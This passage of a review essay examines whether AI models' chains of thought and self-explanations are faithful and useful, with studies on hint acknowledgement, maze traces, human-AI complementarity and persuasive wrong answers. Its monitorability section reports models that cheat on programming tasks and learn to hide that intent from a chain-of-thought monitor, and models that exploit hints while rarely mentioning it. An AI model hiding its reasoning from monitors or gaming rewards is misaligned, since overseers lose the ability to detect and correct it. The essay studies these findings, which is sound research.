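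These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but the tests differed. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both, and its rate in Young's was 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher rates therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

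The choice of judge also made a large difference within Young's own study. He scored the same texts a second way, by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and passing the texts without them to a panel of three language models. This table gives the percentage of texts that acknowledged the hint according to each method:

| Content of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
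| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag in the question gives this answer as the key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly every text influenced by the professor's hint contained the kind of words the search looked for, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the text presented the answer as depending on the hint. A model might write "the professor says B, but let me work it out myself" and then arrive at B. A word search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a stricter judge may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the word search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. Young compared the two methods but did not check them against human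 labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

Some of the 10,276 switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. When a model has low confidence in an answer, any change in wording may change that answer. If it switches at random from the right answer to one of the three wrong ones, it will pick the hinted answer a third of the time. In such cases, its written reasoning leaves out the hint because the hint had no influence.

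Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that a user would read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Another possible explanation is that he had asked the models to select one option, and a short reply to that request need not discuss the hint. Someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

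### When a text leaves out the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider option B, and the model then does a calculation that supports B. If an error in the calculation would have changed the model's answer, the calculation helped produce that answer. A chain of thought that includes the calculation but omits the hint is then incomplete, but what it reports is true.

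This is a fair objection to calling such a text a fabrication. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model answered B rather than C, because the hint made that difference. Explanation A (high debt and a short credit history) likewise leaves out the old phone, which made the difference in that case.

Hint tests also cover only a narrow range of influences. In an experiment Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate for one kind of hint is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and probably a worse guide to influences nobody planted, such as an applicant's surname. Researchers have also found unfaithful chains of thought without planting hints, but their frequency is harder to measure when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

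### The case against calling the text thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling these texts "reasoning traces" or "thoughts". They prefer "intermediate tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). They argue that the comparison to human thinking has little evidence to support it, gives people false confidence in wrong answers, and leads researchers in unproductive directions.

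Kambhampati and colleagues' best-known example is the "aha moment". DeepSeek reported with some excitement that its model would write "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly understood something. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in her mind. They reply that the model has no lasting internal state that could have changed, and that the only difference when it produces the next token is that the text now contains "aha". This shows that the word alone is no evidence of insight, but the computation that produced it may still have detected an error. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

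Their main objection concerns whether the text leads logically to the answer, not whether it resembles human reasoning, which they consider hard to pin down. On this view, a page of odd symbols would be acceptable as reasoning if each line followed from the last, while fluent English with no logical connection to the answer would not be.

Checking the logic of a model's account can show whether the account supports the answer, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which leads logically to 95, but it had used another method. A model could also truthfully report that it had guessed, and that report would not lead logically to its answer.

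Kambhampati and colleagues apply their argument only to the raw text a model produces before its answer. They expect explanations written afterwards, like those people give, to teach or persuade more than to record the reasoning. They don't object to studying how the raw text helps the model. They accept that some passages may happen to make sense as reasoning, but think users can't rely on this.

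They conclude that people should trust an answer because someone has verified it, regardless of how the text before it reads. This is good advice for a proof or a computer program but much less useful to the loan applicant. No independent check can tell her whether "refuse" was the correct answer, and she wants to know what the decision depended on.

### Training on irrelevant and incorrect steps

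If a chain of thought helps because its steps make sense, a model trained on nonsensical steps should do worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every step, whereas nobody can reliably check pages of ordinary English.

They used A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

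f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is 4 steps from the start, with the goal 3 cells across and 2 up, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. A written trace of the search records each cell as the method lists it and as the method finishes with it, along with g and h.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the mazes and their solutions alone. Another also learned to write the correct trace before each solution. A third learned to write a trace from a different maze, so the steps were unrelated to the problem. They tested the models on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind and 1,000 open, cave-like ones.

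| Text before the solution in training | Mazes solved, same kind | Valid traces among those solved | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | n/a | 0.1% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Trace of another maze | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant traces helped about as much as the correct ones on familiar mazes, and slightly more on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers replaced only some of the correct traces with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of irrelevant traces grew. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than the text's meaning.

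Training that rewarded only correct solutions could make the traces worse. One model had first learned from correct traces of a different type of maze. This training then raised the share of new mazes of that type it solved from 56% to 89%, but lowered the share of those solutions with a valid trace from 81% to 43%. Developers commonly train reasoning models this way, rewarding correct answers without checking the text that comes before them.

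Trace length wasn't a reliable sign of effort either. Kambhampati and colleagues took a model trained on complex mazes and tested it on empty grids, where the path is obvious. It often failed, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

The maze experiments show that text can improve a model's answers without making sense to a reader, but they don't show that large language models' text makes no sense. The model trained on correct traces usually wrote valid ones for the familiar mazes it solved, and a small network with a vocabulary of 944 tokens may not behave like a model trained on much of the internet. Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for larger models that had already learned English. When they trained such models to answer questions, incorrect steps paired with correct answers worked better than correct steps. Still, a model can learn from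 a bad example without using the example's steps to solve problems, so these results are better evidence about how training works than about whether a particular chain of thought is faithful.

### Text that helps models and text that helps readers

The text that is best for training a model may be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text as training material for four small language models, using questions about which events overlapped in time:

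- chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those chains of thought by another model
- explanations that the other model wrote from them
- short, correct derivations produced by a program, which pick out the relevant facts

Three of the four models answered most accurately when trained on R1's chains of thought. The researchers then showed each kind of text to a separate group of 25 people, who read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. R1's texts received the lowest ratings on every measure of interpretability. R1's texts scored 3.46 on whether readers could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for the program's derivations. Readers also found R1's texts more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

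On one measure, called faithfulness, R1's texts scored about 3.3 and the program's derivations scored more than 4.7. The raters could not see the model's workings and judged whether each text had major gaps and whether it agreed with the facts in the passage. Their ratings therefore measure perceived faithfulness, and a text could score 5 on both questions while misreporting how the model reached its answer. The derivations, which scored higher, were not a record of any language model's reasoning.

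Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for users. This makes sense if the aim is readable explanations. But an explanation written for the reader can leave out what the model relied on. Wick and Thompson's expert system had the same problem because it constructed a separate argument for its users.

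### Guessing which steps depend on which

Readers who can follow a chain of thought may still misunderstand how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced a later one. They used chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple school mathematics problems that both models solved.

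To find which earlier sentences influenced a later one, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the removed one. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each with four candidate sentences, exactly one of which changed the later sentence's meaning when removed. They also showed participants how the later sentence would begin without that candidate.

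Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48% right. Taking longer did not help, and neither did a scientific education or experience with AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Participants did better with R1's texts (37.8%) than with Qwen-3's (20.9%, below chance).

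In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model repeats these facts, writes that it should break the problem down step by step, and later states that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing the earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference to this later statement, although a reader would naturally connect the two. This is presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question. Removing the remark about breaking the problem down did change what the model wrote next.

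The example suggests a weakness in the test, because "Let me break this down" may influence which sentence comes next without contributing anything to the answer. The same could be true of a sentence in a person's notes. Readers who chose the sentence with the distance may have been right about where the information came from and wrong only about what prompted the model to repeat it at that point. The study did not include human writing, so it can't show that models' texts are harder to interpret in this way than people's. It does show that readers can agree on how a text's sentences are connected and still fail to predict what happens when one is missing.

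### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an account of how a text can help a model without explaining what it does. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text, and then starts again with the longer text as its input. If S is the text after k tokens and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "followed by". Apart from the text, nothing passes from one round to the next that the model could not recompute from the text. The text is therefore the model's stored state, meaning the information it needs to continue.

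They compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write down the results you needed later, perhaps in abbreviations, but you wouldn't have room to write how you got them. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

Their mathematical example uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. To get the next one, a program can multiply the first by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, then add the products:

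(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but a list of them doesn't show the rule the program follows. Another program could produce the same list with a different rule, whose last step is 14 × 18/6 = 42. Anyone who treats the list as an account of the method is assuming that a record of results is a complete record of the calculation.

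The text may also mean something different to the model than it does to readers. A program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 whenever it read one back. It would write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve some purpose in the model other than reconsidering. This analogy shows only that private meanings are possible, and finding out how common they are requires experiments.

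One experiment suggests that the ordinary meaning of a chain of thought, or at least a meaning that models share, often matters to the answer. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested whether five models reached the same answer when given the same chain of thought, with any statement of the answer removed. On 100 medical calculations, sharing a chain of thought raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. The models often agreed on a wrong answer, so the increase did not come only from solving the problems correctly.

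If a chain of thought were written in a code that only one model understood, other models could not have used it this way. But at least three of the five models belong to or derive from the Qwen family, and similar training could lead them to interpret text in similar ways. The result also does not establish that the original model reached its answer for the reasons in the text, because it concerns only what the text leads other models to conclude.

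### What a chain of thought can still reveal

A chain of thought may be useful for supervision even if it isn't a complete account of the model's reasoning. Monitorability is how well a person or program reading the text can detect what a model is doing or about to do. For example, an inspector might read the chain of thought to catch a model that plans to cheat on a test. She needs to know only whether such plans appear in the text often enough for her to notice them, not every cause of the model's behaviour.

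Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should monitor models' written reasoning for misbehaviour while this is still possible. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results when a task is hard enough. If it needs many steps to work out how to deceive someone, some of those steps will probably appear in the text. Models also tend to write out their plans even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and recommended using it alongside other safeguards.

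A model that has to use its text as memory can't leave out everything important, which supports part of this argument. However, it might store the information in a form that the inspector misreads. Hint tests may also underestimate how well the text would reveal complicated plans. A model can copy an answer from a hint in a single step without needing to write about it, but planning an elaborate fraud without writing anything down would be much harder.

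In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model that read another model's chain of thought could detect when that second model was cheating on programming tasks. But when the researchers penalised the second model for chains of thought that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. Chen and colleagues had a more discouraging result when they rewarded models for exploiting hints to wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

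Austin Meek and colleagues later measured monitorability and found that it varies sharply between model families. They also found that a model can look faithful by the usual tests and still be hard to monitor because its written reasoning leaves out important factors. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra.

Korbak and colleagues were right that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning is fragile. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers train models on whatever intermediate text gives the best answers, including strings of numbers that correspond to no words. There is some evidence that this improves accuracy, but it would also remove the text an inspector could read. The choice therefore depends on how much accuracy is worth giving up for the chance to catch misbehaviour.

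### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers can also train a model's self-explanations to be more faithful. Cheah and colleagues did this by making small changes to questions. In one of their examples, the model has to say why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers change the text to "Jordan secretly stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the word "secretly" only if it changed the answer, and should always mention it in that case.

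The researchers rewarded a model whenever its explanation mentioned an added word or phrase that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose an added phrase changes the answer in 50 cases out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those and in 10 of the others. The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

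A model that mentioned every added phrase would score 0, but it would get a perfect score on a hint test that counts only cases where the hint changed the answer.

Before training, two models with about 8 billion parameters scored close to zero. After training, they scored 0.664 and 0.607 for added opinions, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A, and 0.536 and 0.404 for added words. The improvement carried over to question sets outside the training data, but much less from one kind of addition to the other. When trained only on added words, one model scored 0.178 on opinions and the other showed no transfer.

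The researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still did not mention the influence. A model may thus identify an influence when asked about it directly but leave it out when asked to explain its answer.

It is less certain that the trained models had learned to report on their own reasoning. The researchers gave each model the changed question and its answer afresh and had it write an explanation from these. The model could instead have learned which kinds of additions usually change its answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants may have relied on general beliefs about what influences people. A test for self-knowledge would have to compare the model's explanations with predictions by another model that had seen the same examples. A general rule about which additions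 matter could still make explanations more accurate, but it would be less reliable in unusual cases.

Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they labelled the influential additions before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. Some of the higher scores may therefore have come from changes in the models' decisions instead of better explanations. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to cite something irrelevant but may leave out context that a reader needs.

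A lender could apply the same reward to a language model that had learned to decide as the formula does. An explanation of the refusal would earn one reward for mentioning the phone, one for leaving out debt, and one for leaving out credit history. C (the old phone) would earn all three, and A would earn none.

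## Usefulness to the reader as a standard

A true explanation may not help its reader, as when the lender sends its formula (answer B) to an applicant who can't read formulas. Judging how useful an explanation is requires knowing who will read it and what that person wants to do.

### Three readers of the same answers

Suppose that three people ask about the refusal. The applicant wants to get the loan next time. An auditor at the bank wants to know whether the lender refuses people on grounds outside its written credit policy, which mentions only debt and credit history. An engineer has orders to take the phone out of the formula and wants to know what the model will do afterwards. The three answers help them to different degrees:

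| Reader | Most useful | Next | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | C (old phone) | B (formula) | A (debt and short credit history) |
| Auditor | B | C | A |
| Engineer | B | A | C |

C helps the applicant most, because a newer phone would lower her score to 2. She could work this out from B with some effort. A is worse than no answer, since she may spend years paying off her debts and then get another refusal.

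The auditor learns from B that the formula uses the phone and nothing else outside the policy. She also learns about the phone from C, but can't tell whether the formula uses postcodes too. If she reads only A, she will conclude that the lender follows its policy.

The engineer can also see from B that removing the phone would make the lender approve everyone unless she lowered the threshold as well, because the highest possible score would be 2 and the lender refuses only at 3 or more. A is less useful to her than B, but it correctly lists debt and credit history as the other things that add points against applicants, whereas C describes only the part she is about to delete. A can rank above C here because she isn't asking why the lender refused this applicant.

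The order can also change for the same reader. If the applicant suspects that the lender recorded her details wrongly, B helps her more than C. A score of 5 is possible only if the lender recorded her as having all three features, so she can check each one.

### Measures of usefulness

Researchers measure usefulness in several ways because readers have different tasks. For someone who wants to know what a model will do next, the natural measure is simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps a person predict the model's behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict how the models would answer a changed question. Without an explanation, people tended to expect the original answer again. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong.

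The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions, so a simulatability score depends on the test as well as the explanation. If a lender tested its letters only on applicants with new phones, A would look fairly good.

When a person makes a decision with a model's help, researchers can measure the accuracy of the two together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the pair complementary if it makes smaller errors than either would alone. If L stands for the average error, the condition is

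L(person and model) < the smaller of L(person) and L(model)

A doctor who misgrades 20 scans in 100 and a model that misgrades 10 are complementary only if they misgrade fewer than 10 together.

A person's accuracy when using a model may not show whether they notice its mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, a doctor who accepts all its outputs will also be right 90% of the time, without catching a single error. Researchers can therefore also count how many wrong outputs and how many correct ones she rejects.

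The applicant needs an explanation she can act on or use to contest the decision. Researchers could test this by counting how many people like her get the loan after following A and how many after following C. Asking them which letter they liked better would not reveal the difference. Jin and colleagues make a similar point by comparing explanations to statistical tests. A scientist uses a test to find out whether a hypothesis holds, so nobody should design the test to favour that hypothesis. In the same way, someone who reads an explanation to find out whether a model is fair needs one that could show the model is unfair.

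### Explanation as help with inferences

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, defend tying explanations to readers and tasks on philosophical grounds. They start from the view that explaining something means conveying information to an audience so that the audience understands it. They add that understanding is the ability to draw the inferences needed for a particular purpose. A person may know many facts about computers from a textbook, but if she can't infer from them why her own computer has stopped working, we would hesitate to say she understands computers.

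On their definition, a system is explainable to an audience, for a purpose, to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs. B therefore makes the refusal explainable to the engineer but not to an applicant who can't read formulas.

The purposes that count depend on the conversation in which someone calls a system explainable or unexplainable, so they may not be the reader's own. An applicant who is refused may want only a polite letter, while a regulator thinks she should be able to contest the decision. Nyrup and Robinson regard this dependence on context as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether a system is explainable often disagree about what its users should be able to do with it.

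Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on data not used to develop it. The developers called it interpretable because it is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, which represent clinical details and activity in known areas of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to build on the result, since they can compare the weights with earlier findings. This doesn't show that it is as explainable to a doctor deciding about life support, who has to draw different inferences.

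An audience may be unable to draw the inferences it needs because the explainer keeps information secret, the audience doesn't know the technical terms, or the model is too complex to reason about. Even a simple rule can puzzle people if they can't connect it with what they know. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in certain pixels of camera images. If the pixels are scattered over many cameras, nobody can say what they represent. If they show a main road leading to the junction, the prediction makes sense. If they show a car park in another part of the city, people can see what the model responds to but not why it predicts a jam.

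C has the same weakness as the car park, since few people could say why an old phone would predict default. The applicant can act on C without knowing why, but the auditor can't use it to judge the lender's policy.

In 2019 the philosopher Andrés Páez also argued that explainable AI should aim at understanding. He thought this would let researchers relax the requirement that an explanation be strictly true, which he considered impossible to meet for many trained models. A simpler model that approximates the original can help people understand it despite being inaccurate in places. A metro map similarly distorts distances but still helps passengers reach the right station.

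The map works because passengers use it for the order of the stations, which it shows correctly. It would often mislead someone deciding whether to walk. So Páez's argument supports explanations that are inaccurate only in ways that don't matter to the reader's task. It doesn't support sending A to the applicant, because A leaves out the one thing that would change her result.

### Doubts about explaining how a model works

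Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretable models mainly as a means to ends such as avoiding discrimination or knowing when to trust an output, and that they can often achieve these ends in other ways. For example, an inspector can find out whether a lender discriminates by comparing its decisions about different groups, as Norvig also recommended. A hospital can find out whether a diagnostic model is reliable by testing it on patients with known diagnoses.

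Nyrup and Robinson describe a case that fits this view. Mark Sendak and colleagues built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians who used it wanted to know what data it used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. None of these facts about the tool describes how it reached a particular output. The clinicians did not want an interpretation of what had caused the sepsis, because they would give the same treatment regardless.

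Krishnan's alternatives suit people who can study many decisions. The applicant has only her own, so she can't compare it with how the lender treated other people. An inspector may not think of comparing phones until someone shows her the formula, so information about how the model works can help her choose the right test.

In 2019, Scott Robbins objected to the demand for explanations. He argued that an explanation helps people judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, and in that case they could write the rules themselves and would not need a trained model. He concluded that people should decide which decisions to leave to such models instead of requiring the models to be explainable.

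The dilemma assumes that people know either all the acceptable reasons or none of them. The lender may be sure that debt should count and phones should not, but not know how much weight to give debt. A trained model could then supply the weight, and an explanation could show whether the model had also used the phone. Robbins's argument is stronger when a model finds a pattern that nobody understands, because a doctor who learns which pattern the model used may still not know whether to rely on it.

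### Whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments in which people make decisions with AI help have given less support to explanations than many researchers hoped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the pair, so people would have done best by always following it. They therefore tested a system about as accurate as their participants on three datasets, so that person and system might correct each other's mistakes.

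People and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Greater acceptance helps when the recommendation is right but does harm when it is wrong.

The experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours had a similar result. According to the main report on it, from 2024, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% after seeing the AI system's grade. When they also saw a heat map, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further increase could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers suggested that the heat maps showed where the system had looked but gave no clinical reasons that could help a surgeon spot a mistake.

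In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems older than today's chatbots. Few experiments since then have measured how accurate people's decisions are when they use language models' explanations, rather than how much people trust those explanations.

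*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that such results occur because an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the recommendation. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on a scan usually doesn't, because the surgeon still has to grade the tumour herself to know whether the AI's grade is right. The loan officer is even worse off, because no explanation can show her whether the applicant would have repaid.

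According to the paper, explanations can be useful even when they don't improve the decision at hand, because they can help with tasks that concern the model as a whole or future cases. Developers have used them to find misleading patterns in models, and regulators can use them to check compliance. People may also learn something from a model that outperforms them and apply it to later cases, as the chess grandmasters did with AlphaZero.

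### What a person and a model need to outperform either alone

Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about complementary pairs. They assume that a person either accepts the model's output or decides alone, and that her chance of accepting it depends on how plausible she finds the explanation.

By one theorem, the pair can't be more accurate than its better member if plausibility has nothing to do with whether the output is right. Suppose a model grades 90% of scans correctly and a surgeon 80%. If she accepts 60% of its grades, regardless of whether they are right, their accuracy together is

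0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

This is an average of 0.9 and 0.8, so no acceptance rate can raise it above 0.9.

The other theorem states what the pair needs instead. The surgeon must accept right outputs more often than wrong ones, and by a large enough margin. One can work out the margin by assuming that she is equally likely to be right on every scan. Let a be the model's accuracy and h the surgeon's, and let r and w be the shares of the model's right and wrong outputs that she accepts. When the model is the more accurate of the two, the pair does better than either alone if

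(1 − a)(1 − w)h > a(1 − r)(1 − h)

The left side counts the model's mistakes that she rejects and corrects. The right side counts its correct grades that she rejects and replaces with wrong ones. For 100 scans, with a = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the results are:

| Right grades she accepts | Wrong grades she accepts | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Right together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 86 |
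| 80% | 60% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 89.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 5.6 | 3.6 | 92 |

If she accepts 80% of the model's right grades and 60% of its wrong ones, she can partly tell them apart, but the pair still does slightly worse than the model alone. The model makes so few mistakes that her needless corrections outweigh the useful ones. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, pairs could outperform both members more easily when the person and the model were about equally accurate.

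The theorems don't cover every way people use advice. Suppose the surgeon grades the 50 easiest scans correctly but only 30 of the other 50, while the model makes five mistakes in each half. If she knows to grade the easy ones herself and accept the model's grades for the rest, the pair gets 50 + 45 = 95 right without any explanation. Something like this may explain how the pairs that Bansal and colleagues studied improved without help from explanations.

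Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat a model's output as a second opinion instead of accepting or ignoring it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that when there are more than two possible answers, a discussion with the model may even lead a person to one that neither had proposed. The theorems are most useful for warning developers that making all explanations more convincing can't teach people when to disagree with the model.

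### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, with an answer and an explanation by a language model for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

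Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling the two apart, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was higher on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. So the people who most needed help from an explanation were the least able to tell when it was misleading.

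Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found a related effect on common-sense questions, which people can answer without help. For each of 100 questions about social situations and general knowledge, they had the language model GPT-4o argue for and against the right answer and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs.

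They collected 3,000 ratings of how likely the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The table gives the averages:

| Arguments shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
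| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more likely but right answers seem less likely. Palta and colleagues suggest that people grow suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. For example, a listener may start to doubt that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio if a friend explains at length why it is. After reading the arguments, people separated right answers from wrong ones less sharply, and showing them both sides did not restore the original gap between the two.

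Herrewijnen and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that people find models' self-explanations persuasive even when the answers are wrong. In both, however, the researchers told the model which answer to defend, so it was not explaining an answer it had reached itself. Fan and colleagues also discarded its least convincing texts. The experiments therefore show how persuasive such text can be, but not how often models mislead people in ordinary use. Both also measured ratings instead of decisions. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about self-knowledge, the participants who said they had relied on the explanation may have been mistaken.

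### Whether a useful explanation can be false

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations help people but reveal nothing about how the model works. The system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. In fact, it highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when its output is correct, and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones.

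Suppose the system classifies 80 of 100 film reviews correctly, and a user working alone would get 70% right. If she accepts the output whenever she sees content words and decides for herself whenever she sees punctuation, she gets

80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94

of them right. This is the best case under the theorems, because she accepts every right output and no wrong ones. Yet every explanation she read was false. The model did not base its verdict on the highlighted words, and an engineer who deleted them would probably see no change in the output.

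The highlighting works as a signal. A green light for right outputs and a red light for wrong ones would help the user just as much, without any claim about the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg say the example is extreme. A system that could always detect its own errors could correct them by switching its verdict, if every review had to be either positive or negative. But a much weaker connection between convincing explanations and right outputs would also improve people's decisions, which is why they don't accept better decisions as evidence of faithfulness.

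Nyrup and Robinson consider an even stranger case, in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. They accept that information about the stars is a good explanation if its only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. But they argue that this is rarely the only purpose, since relatives usually want the story to be accurate too. Giving them only a comforting story would be paternalistic and might be manipulative.

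They would rather have people argue about which purposes matter than settle the question by defining "explanation" to exclude false ones. That seems reasonable for philosophical debate, but it makes "useful" a poor guarantee for the person who receives the explanation, because someone else may have chosen the purpose. A lender could call A useful because it reduces complaints, and by that measure it might be.

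Herrewijnen and colleagues take a stricter position. They want explanations to be actionable, meaning that people can use them to make better-informed decisions and take effective action, but they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They treat faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient, because a faithful explanation may be too technical to use or irrelevant to the reader's task.

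The random highlighting is only an apparent counterexample. Its users act on false explanations and do better, but this is safe only as long as convincing words accompany right outputs. If the system started to highlight content words on its mistakes too, perhaps because it was given a new kind of review, users would have no way to notice. A faithful explanation doesn't depend on such a hidden connection, though it can still fail to help.

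Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that people treat a language model's self-explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of as accounts of how the model reached its answer. This seems to conflict with their own requirement. A model might list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The list could be useful even if the model had chosen the diagnosis it ranked highest in some other way.

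The conflict disappears if one asks what an explanation is meant to describe. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* distinguishes an explanation that accompanies a decision model, which has to correspond to that model, from one that stands alone, which has to correspond to the evidence and knowledge it draws on. The doctor can check a list of symptoms against the patient, so it doesn't matter to her how the model came to write it. The applicant asked why the lender refused her, and she can check the answer only against the lender's model.

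Arguments still have to be good, and readers have to be able to judge them. Herrewijnen and colleagues offer no experiment of their own, and Palta and colleagues found, discouragingly, that arguments on both sides made people's judgments less clear. But people already knew the answers to most of the questions in that study, so the arguments could do little except confuse them. A doctor faced with a rare disease might benefit more from a list of considerations she had not thought of.

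### What European law requires

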